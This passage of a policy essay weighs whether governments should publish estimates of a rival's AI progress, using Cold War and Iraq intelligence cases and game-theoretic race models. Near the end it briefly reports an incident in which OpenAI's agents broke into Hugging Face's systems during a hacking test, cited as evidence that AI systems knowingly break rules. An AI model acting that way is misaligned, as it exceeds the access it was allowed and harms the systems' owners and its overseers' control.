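Governments can also say too little about a rival's programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, and soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian laboratories and factories that secretly developed such weapons. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

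Western governments had some warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. By 1984 the Reagan administration was publicly accusing the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive programme, but it didn't know how big the programme was. Western governments learned its size only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the programme had existed.

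The agencies had struggled for reasons that also apply to AI. A vaccine factory looks much like one that grows anthrax, and a data centre can serve customers or train a secret model. Very few people who knew the whole network could talk to a foreigner. An earlier accusation may also have made the public harder to convince. In 1981 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, said that the Soviet Union's allies in South-East Asia were using poisons called "yellow rain". Scientists who examined yellow spots of the supposed poison argued that they were bee droppings.

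Officials often understate a danger by saying that they have "no evidence" of it. How reassuring this should be depends on how likely they were to find the evidence. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival has a secret programme, and would have a 20 per cent chance of detecting one. If it finds nothing, the probability falls only to:

(0.50 × 0.80) / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 1) ≈ 44%

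If the agency had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the programme, the same lack of evidence would lower the probability that the programme exists to 9 per cent. Listeners can't tell these two cases apart when an official says only "we have no evidence". She could add that her agency would probably have missed the programme, but that would also reassure the rival's security staff.

After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately, and their ambassadors delivered a joint protest in May 1990. The two governments wanted to stop the programme without weakening Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, or damaging arms talks. Western inspectors visited some of the sites in 1991, while the public still knew little about the programme.

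Trying not to repeat an underestimate can also lead analysts to overestimate. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than American agencies had thought, and analysts in 2002 didn't want to underestimate it again.

### Does political pressure change estimates?

The political scientist Joshua Rovner argues in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders pressure intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy and face strong opposition at home. These leaders need the agencies' apparent agreement to win the argument. Leaders who haven't made such a commitment can ignore an estimate they dislike.

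Rovner uses two cases from the Vietnam War to argue that leaders are more likely to put pressure on analysts after committing themselves in public. In 1964, CIA analysts doubted that the loss of South Vietnam would quickly bring down its neighbours. President Johnson paid little attention, and nobody made them change their minds. By 1967, Johnson had assured the public that the war was going well. When CIA analysts estimated that the enemy had far more fighters than the military's figures showed, they came under pressure and the agency accepted a lower count. Rovner explains the American and British statements on Iraq in the same way.

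Others think political pressure contributed less to the intelligence failure over Iraq. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Robert Jervis argued that analysts drew reasonable conclusions from Saddam's past behavior but failed to test them or notice how little direct evidence they had. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Saddam had some banned weapons. The Senate committee in 2004 and a presidential commission in 2005 found no evidence that officials had forced analysts to change their judgements, though the commission thought the atmosphere had discouraged doubt.

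Political pressure on analysts is hard to prove, because an analyst who knows what the president wants may provide it without being told to. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. But the agencies might also have changed their judgements because of new reports, some of them false.

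Comparing the secret estimate with the white paper avoids part of this difficulty. The agencies had the same evidence for both, so Jervis's explanation can account for the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons, but not for the missing dissents. The omissions fit Rovner's theory better, although careless merging could have caused some of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims* reports that a later Senate inquiry criticised White House officials for leaving out disagreements and uncertainties, but reached a mixed verdict on whether they had misused the intelligence.

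Rovner's conditions could easily arise over AI. If a president has promised to win the race and critics are calling for a pause, he might want the agencies to shape their official estimate of the rival's progress. They could say that the lead is large, which would make his policy look successful, or that it is small, which would make a pause look reckless.

### Dissents and legislators

The simplest safeguard is to publish disagreements between agencies. American intelligence agencies did this in August 2021, when they released a summary of their views on the origin of COVID-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought, with low confidence, that the first infection probably came from an animal. One agency thought, with moderate confidence, that it probably came from a laboratory accident, and three others couldn't choose between the two explanations. The summary did not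 name the agencies or their sources, but anyone could see how divided they were. Legislators would learn much more from a similar summary about a rival's AI than from a single agreed sentence.

The American rule that a sanitised version must match the secret one in its judgements and confidence levels should also prevent much of the kind of editing done in 2002. It may not stop an editor from omitting an entire judgement, such as the one about when Saddam would attack.

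Legislators can check public claims against the secret assessments behind them, but only if they read those assessments. In 2002 members of Congress had access to the full estimate on Iraq before they voted. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past its summary. The Senate committee's comparison of the public and secret versions appeared 21 months after the vote. If checking a claim about AI took that long, the models it described would no longer be in use.

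Legislators can also push for stronger claims. After Jay Clayton's confirmation hearing in July 2026, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked him in writing whether it was "plausible, if not probable" that China and other adversaries were campaigning against American AI data centres. Clayton replied that he didn't know whether the agencies had any reporting on such a campaign, according to *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026).

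The House Intelligence Committee is more worried about a missed danger. Its *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), which members approved for release on 31 August, covers the reforms made since the 2001 terrorist attacks, with AI as one of many subjects. The International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026) quotes testimony from Benjamin Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins University professor, who compared AI to the threat the government had failed to imagine before those attacks. IANS's *US panel flags emerging terrorism threats* lists recommendations to prepare for unexpected dangers from AI and to reduce unnecessary secrecy. Less secrecy could help outsiders check official claims, though the committee's stated concern was that agencies were failing to share information with one another.

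The National Intelligence Council, which would normally produce a national estimate of a rival's AI, contradicted President Trump in April 2025. It judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the operations of the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. Trump had claimed the opposite when he used a wartime law to deport alleged members. In May, Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy. Her office said she was removing politics from intelligence. Critics said she was punishing analysts for an unwelcome judgement, which the timing fits but doesn't prove.

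Whatever the motive, other analysts could reasonably conclude that contradicting the president was risky. In written questions to Clayton in 2026, Senator Michael Bennet called the council's staffing "depleted" and asked whether Clayton would restore a group that Gabbard had abolished, whose work included studying long-term trends in technology. Clayton promised to review the council's composition and effectiveness but did not commit to restoring the group.

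Bennet also asked whether Clayton would correct a senior official who made false claims about foreign interference in American elections. Clayton answered that his role was to give accurate intelligence to the president, policymakers, commanders and Congress. He promised that his own public statements would reflect the agencies' assessments, but did not promise to publicly correct anyone else's.

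### Should the intelligence chief also run AI policy?

On 4 October 2026 President Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to also lead the new Super Intelligence Force. The announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), tasked the force with ensuring that America "continues to lead the World". The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

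Combining the posts has practical advantages. Clayton can see the secret intelligence on China, and his new job puts him in contact with American developers, so he can learn about both sides of the capability gap. *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025), by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and security research group, had already urged the next Director to order regular comparisons of American and foreign technology. A policymaker who can question the analysts himself may also understand their doubts better than one who reads a summary. Two weeks after the appointment, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington.

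But Clayton could have ordered the comparison as Director without taking charge of policy. By taking both jobs, he became responsible for keeping the American lead and for the agencies that estimate its size. He had also publicly opposed a pause before his appointment. If an analyst finds that China is further behind than people think, that would weaken the case against a pause, and the analyst now has to send the finding to Clayton's office.

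American intelligence has had a similar problem before. Until 2005, the head of the CIA also coordinated the other intelligence agencies. An account from the University of Southern California's Dornsife College calls this a conflict of interest and says CIA directors spent most of their time on their own agency. Congress created Clayton's post partly to separate the two jobs. At his confirmation hearing, Clayton said it was "difficult to be both operations and oversight", MeriTalk reported. He was explaining why his office should leave daily intelligence work to the agencies, but the same difficulty arises when he oversees estimates and runs a policy that depends on them.

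The public also can't tell which role he is speaking in. When he said in November that America was "leading by so much", he might have been summarising an estimate or defending the administration's record. Butler's committee warned about this mixture of assessment and advocacy, and it took a formal review to uncover Britain's mistake.

The case for separating the roles is stronger, at least for anything the government publishes. If an estimate of China's AI happened to support Clayton's policy, outsiders couldn't check whether the evidence or the policy came first. Nobody has shown that he has changed an estimate, and he may never try to. If he keeps both posts, he could let the National Intelligence Council publish its judgements on rival AI under its own name, with any dissents, and without his approval of the wording. The council would need enough analysts, and they would have to believe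 that they wouldn't lose their jobs over an unwelcome answer.

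## Does publishing an estimate make an arms race more likely?

An official who announces that a rival's AI is close behind gives the rival, as well as laboratories and legislators in her own country, a reason to hurry. But if she says nothing, each country has to guess how far the other has got, and a frightened government will probably guess too high. Researchers who build mathematical models of technology races have worked out some of the conditions under which each argument holds.

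### A model of the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, imagine two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as an advanced AI system or a new biological weapon. Each state has a research capability, x, which it can't change during the race, and chooses a safety effort, s, between 0 and 1. Work on safety slows a state down, so its performance is

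k = x − s

The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η (eta) is enmity, or how much a state minds its rival winning.

A state that leads by Δ in performance wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−mΔ))

where m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, and 88 per cent of the time when m is 10.

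Decisiveness affects what a state gains by neglecting safety. Suppose a state trails by 0.2, both states have a safety effort of 0.9, and enmity is 0.9. Cutting its safety effort to 0.5 would give the state a lead of 0.2, but if it won, the chance of a disaster would be 50 per cent instead of 10. When decisiveness (m) is 1, the cut raises the state's chance of winning only from 45 to 55 per cent, and its average payoff falls from 0.45 to 0.32. When m is 10, its chance of winning rises from 12 to 88 per cent, and its average payoff rises from 0.19 to 0.45. The state would therefore cut its safety effort when m is 10 but not when m is 1.

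Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They suspect races are not very decisive early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which efforts will pay off, and become more decisive later. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much better idea of what a bomb required, and more money and secrecy followed.

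### When does it help to know the gap?

The effect of information is easiest to see in the extreme case where the better performer always wins, which *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses. When each of two teams knows only its own capability, a more capable team can be more careful because it will probably win anyway. When both capabilities are public, the leader chooses the highest level of safety at which its rival wouldn't gain by taking even greater risks to overtake it. That level falls as the gap in capability narrows, and it is very low when the teams are close.

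With enmity at 0.9, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for a leader whose capability is 1:

| Rival's capability | Leader knows only its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 47% | 78% |

A leader has less reason to rush if it learns that its rival is far behind, but it cuts its safety effort by more than half if it learns that the rival is close.

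Decisiveness determines which effect matters more across all the races that might happen. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In their main example, public knowledge becomes more dangerous at about m = 6. As decisiveness falls, states that know they are close quickly become more careful, because a small lead no longer wins the race. Under private knowledge, a weak state still cuts corners in case its rival is also weak, and changes its behavior more slowly.

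Enmity also affects whether public or private knowledge is safer. If enmity is at its maximum of 1 and capabilities can lie between 0 and 3, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give a 30 per cent risk of disaster with public knowledge and 15 per cent with private. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities can lie between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent with public knowledge and 78 per cent with private.

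In both models, it is safest if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Governments can't choose this, because a country with working laboratories will learn roughly what those laboratories can do.

Nobody has measured how decisive the race for advanced AI is, so governments can't use the model to settle whether to publish. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, as many new AI models are. But it is unclear what winning would mean. A laboratory that releases the best model this month may lose its lead next month, and a lead of a few weeks is decisive only if the laboratory can use it to get permanently ahead.

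### Races in which rivals can respond

In those two models, each side chooses its safety effort once. In a race that lasts for years, information about a rival can make restraint possible, because a country can slow down, watch what its rival does and speed up again if the rival doesn't do the same.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the leading system gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that ends their profits. They can agree, without a contract, to advance only as fast as safety does, because each knows that if it starts racing, the other will too.

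Internal models weaken this threat. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can race unobserved and build a lead of

L × (1 − g)

before its rival reacts. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and progress stays hidden for six months, the cheat gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is low, the firms can't sustain restraint however quickly they see each other's progress. When it is high, they can sustain restraint despite any delay. Between those levels, restraint is possible only if the delay is short enough. Even then, nothing guarantees it, since racing by both firms remains a stable outcome whatever the delay.

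The two economists recommend that firms commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But an intelligence estimate is a poor substitute for an evaluator, because it would shorten the delay only if the agency could see the rival's internal models, which are the hardest thing for it to see.

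In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, each firm fears its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever the danger. When trust is low enough, the firms race in every equilibrium until the disaster happens. This suggests that a claim about a rival's intentions could do more harm than a claim about its capabilities. A legislator who hears that China is eight months behind may still think China would accept a mutual slowdown, but one who hears that China will never stop has no reason to propose one.

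There is little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that a player's position in the race and an opponent's behavior influenced how safely people played. This casts some doubt on the hope that a competitor will calmly give up once it learns it is behind. But the race was short and artificial, the players risked only their own losses, and the main effects came from exploratory analysis rather than tests of preregistered predictions.

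### Who learns something new?

In the models, making capabilities public gives both sides accurate information about each other. But a rival already knows what its own AI systems can do, so a published estimate of them shows it only what the other government believes, or wants people to think it believes. The government that publishes the estimate has already read it in secret. Legislators, companies and voters at home learn the most, but they are not included in the models.

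Publication may therefore affect a race mainly through domestic politics. Four months after announcing the Soviet atomic test in September 1949, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. His advisers would have known about the test without the announcement, but the public alarm made it harder for him to refuse to build the new bomb.

An estimate can also be wrong. Keep the extreme case in which the better performer always wins, with enmity at 0.9, and suppose that the leading government believes its own published estimate while the rival knows the truth. The results are:

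| True lead | Published lead | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Leader | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | Leader | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Leader | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | Rival | 53% |

When the leader overestimates the rival's progress (the second row), it cuts safety more than it needs to, and the chance of disaster more than doubles. When it underestimates that progress (the last row), it is too cautious to stay ahead, and the rival overtakes it. The chance of disaster is then lower than if the leader had known the truth, because the rival can win without cutting safety as far. Much of the disagreement over AI estimates is about which mistake is worse, and the answer depends partly on how much one minds the rival winning.

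The government also chooses which estimates to publish and when. It might release an alarming estimate before a vote on the defence budget and keep a reassuring one secret, so the public would see a biased selection even if every estimate were honest. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the available information as fixed in their model, and suggest that a later model should let states decide what to disclose and whether to spy.

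### The fear of a German bomb

The atomic bomb shows what can happen when a government doesn't know how far its rival has got. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. By 1944 the American project was costing 0.4 per cent of national income, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Edward Teller, one of its physicists, had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, and although some remained uneasy, they went ahead with the test in July 1945.

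German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt an atomic bomb on an industrial scale. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

The Allies' fear of a German atomic bomb supports the argument that silence leads people to assume the worst, but publishing an estimate would have done little to help. An honest estimate in 1942 would have been that Germany might be ahead, and publishing it would have revealed to Berlin that the Americans thought a bomb was possible. The Allies needed accurate information about the German project, and they could not get it in time.

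The project continued even after better information arrived. Germany surrendered two months before the test, but by then the United States had nearly finished the weapon and was still at war with Japan, so the project no longer depended on the fear that had started it.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American estimates of the Soviet force fell sharply as satellite photographs arrived.

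| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, 1957, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues | Hundreds as early as 1959 |
| US intelligence agencies, 1958 | Could reach 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| US intelligence agencies, June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| US intelligence agencies, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number, 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues | 4 |

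The United States had 40 such missiles in 1961.

Secrecy helped the mistaken belief in a missile gap persist. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, partly because U-2 spy planes had found no sign of a large Soviet force. But he wouldn't publish the photographs, which could not have settled the question anyway because the planes had covered only part of the country. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no gap, and the White House quickly disowned the remark.

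Emery-Xu and colleagues blame private information for the build-up. They think the Soviet Union might have prevented it by proving how many missiles it had, but they also note that Khrushchev's boasts were meant to persuade Washington that it was too far behind to compete. Telling the truth would have required him to admit weakness during a confrontation over Berlin.

The correction achieved little. By their numbers, the United States had 40 missiles in 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Some of the new missiles were already on order, and the Air Force and its supporters in Congress wanted more. Even with an accurate count of Soviet missiles in 1961, McNamara couldn't know how many there would be in 1965. He said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

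The paper offers three other cases as illustrations. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race among its rivals. Most countries without nuclear weapons know they are far behind the nuclear powers and have not tried to catch up. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly revealed that the Soviet Union was a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases fit the model, but they could have other explanations. South Africa's neighbours, for example, could hardly have joined a nuclear race even if they had known about the bombs.

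### Gilpatric's speech

On 21 October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, ended the missile gap as a public issue with a speech to business leaders in Virginia. He said that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. He listed American bombers, submarines and missiles but gave no figure for the Soviet force.

He also didn't mention the Corona photographic satellites, which had done the most to lower the estimates. He said only that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to take Soviet boasts at face value. The remark revealed that Washington had a good source without identifying it. Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, later wrote that officials also briefed allies, deliberately including some whose governments Soviet agents had infiltrated, so that Soviet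 spies would report the same thing to Moscow.

Khrushchev already knew the truth about his missiles, but he learned from the speech that the Americans knew it too and that his bluff had failed. Seven months later he decided to send shorter-range missiles to Cuba, from which they could reach much of the United States.

Hilsman thought the two events were connected. In his account, once the Americans had exposed Soviet weakness, Khrushchev needed a quick and cheap way to make up for it, and he already had plenty of the shorter-range missiles. Others give more weight to Khrushchev's stated wish to protect Cuba after the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, to the American missiles in Turkey, or to Berlin. Khrushchev's memoirs mention both the defence of Cuba and the balance of power.

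The speech probably contributed, but it's hard to say how much. Khrushchev would have been just as far behind if Gilpatric hadn't given it, and the American build-up would have continued. The speech deprived him of the benefit of appearing strong, which mattered most in a crisis. It can't be credited with calming the Berlin crisis that autumn, because Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for a settlement there four days earlier.

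Correcting an exaggerated estimate of China's AI might reduce the pressure on the United States to hurry, because the American public would learn that China is further behind than they feared. But the same statement could humiliate Chinese leaders, or persuade them that the United States is about to gain a permanent advantage, and so increase the pressure on China to hurry.

### Does American talk of a race create one?

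Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that publishing an estimate might make an arms race more likely. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. Rendall and colleagues see no comparable push from Beijing, at least in public, and none of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If Chinese leaders come to believe that they are in such a race, they may feel compelled to compete.

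They also point out that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public and gain from policies that favor speed. In the 1950s the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, produced some of the highest estimates of Soviet missiles. These interests could matter even if neither the companies nor the Air Force lied, because an organisation can sincerely believe the estimate that suits it.

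*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why beliefs about the rival could be so important by comparing two kinds of race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does best by racing whatever the other does, so its beliefs about the rival don't affect its choice. In a trust dilemma, each state would prefer that both hold back, and races only because it expects the other to race.

Suppose, with invented payoffs, that mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, racing alone is worth 3, a race between both is worth 2, and holding back alone is worth 1. If the state thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, it should hold back too when

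4p + 1 × (1 − p) > 3p + 2 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above 50 per cent. An official statement that lowers p from 60 to 40 per cent would start a race that neither side wanted. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the state would race at any value of p, and the statement would change nothing.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma because a race could lead to war, a loss of control over the technology, or the end of democracy in the country that wins. They reason from the assumptions of people who favor a race. If superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance, China would have reason to attack American data centers before the United States finished building it. But a leader who thinks the dangers are small would regard the race as a prisoner's dilemma and ignore their advice against racing.

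Their argument makes the emphasis on China's aims in the American threat assessments look riskier. A nervous reader could easily mistake a stated aim to lead for a refusal to slow down.

The evidence that American talk has changed Chinese behavior is still weak. Rendall and colleagues show that the talk exists and that China's public conduct doesn't match it, but not that any Chinese decision was a response to American statements. Public conduct also can't rule out a secret project, which Beijing would have good reasons to hide. Official statements may matter less to Chinese leaders than export controls on chips or the size of American data centers, which they can see for themselves. Rendall and colleagues say Washington has sent mixed signals even on chip controls, since it has loosened them several times and let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under conditions.

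### What if the estimate is too low?

People who worry more about understating China's progress fear that the United States will rely on a lead it doesn't have. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would give the United States room to slow down for safety work at the critical moment. On that view, a government that thinks it is twelve months ahead might decide it can safely pause for six. If it is really only three months ahead, China would overtake it during the pause.

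Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan has other weak points. It assumes that China would not go to war to prevent an American superintelligence, and that the United States would use its lead for safety, which they see little sign of in the Trump administration. These are good objections to racing, but they don't make a low estimate harmless. A government that wanted to negotiate a slowdown would also need to know how close China was, because a rival that is nearly level will expect different terms than one that is far behind.

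Underestimates can also cause the panic they were supposed to prevent. Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority before Sputnik, partly because his government underestimated Soviet progress. After Sputnik he made the programme urgent, and a hurried launch attempt in December 1957 failed. The reaction to DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 was milder but similar. A public told for years that a rival is far behind may react more strongly to a surprise than one that has followed the rival's progress.

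Regular estimates might be less provocative than rare ones. If an agency published a range every six months, a small change would seem routine, and the timing would reveal less about the agency's sources or politics. No government has tried this with a rival's AI. The closest examples are the public tests of released Chinese models in 2026, which caused less alarm than the models' launches.

The case that exaggeration is the greater danger is somewhat stronger in decisive races, which are the kind both sides of this argument have in mind. In those races, the overestimate in the earlier table raised the risk of a disaster for everybody, while the underestimate mainly changed who won. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster can reasonably disagree.

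### What could a private channel carry?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. This gives an official worried about a Chinese project an alternative to speaking in public.

A private message avoids some of the domestic politics, since nobody loses face if a government's question gets an awkward answer, and legislators don't demand a crash programme in response. But it doesn't protect sources, because the rival reads it. In the invented case, if the minister's government used the channel to tell the rival what the secret model could do, the laboratory's head of security would still have the same thirty suspects.

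The government could ask about the electricity instead. Other countries can see a data centre's growing power supply and cooling equipment from above, so asking what the extra power is for would reveal very little about the government's sources. The rival might answer that it is running a new service for customers, and might offer proof. It might also lie, and the government would then have to decide whether to believe the informant.

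The channel is better suited to information each side has about itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules. If American agents did the same to a Chinese network, Beijing might take it for a state attack. Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened and which addresses to block, without exposing a spy. A public statement would probably come later and leave out technical details Beijing needed.

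The two governments could also exchange safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each side benefited when the other's weapons were under control. Each country would likewise benefit if the other could control its AI systems, although some safety research also helps developers build stronger models.

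A country that secretly intends to race has a strong incentive to promise restraint, so an assurance given through the channel should raise the other side's trust only a little. Katzke and Futerman want mechanisms to check compliance, and Fudenberg and Koh's evaluators would serve a similar purpose. Governments could use the dialogue to negotiate such checks, but dialogue alone doesn't verify compliance.

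The agreement has not kept accusations out of the newspapers, as the December 2026 report of an AI-assisted break-in at American agencies showed. The incident channel might have suited such a dispute. The Americans could have presented their evidence privately and asked Beijing to stop the hackers, but the evidence would also have shown the hackers how they were caught.
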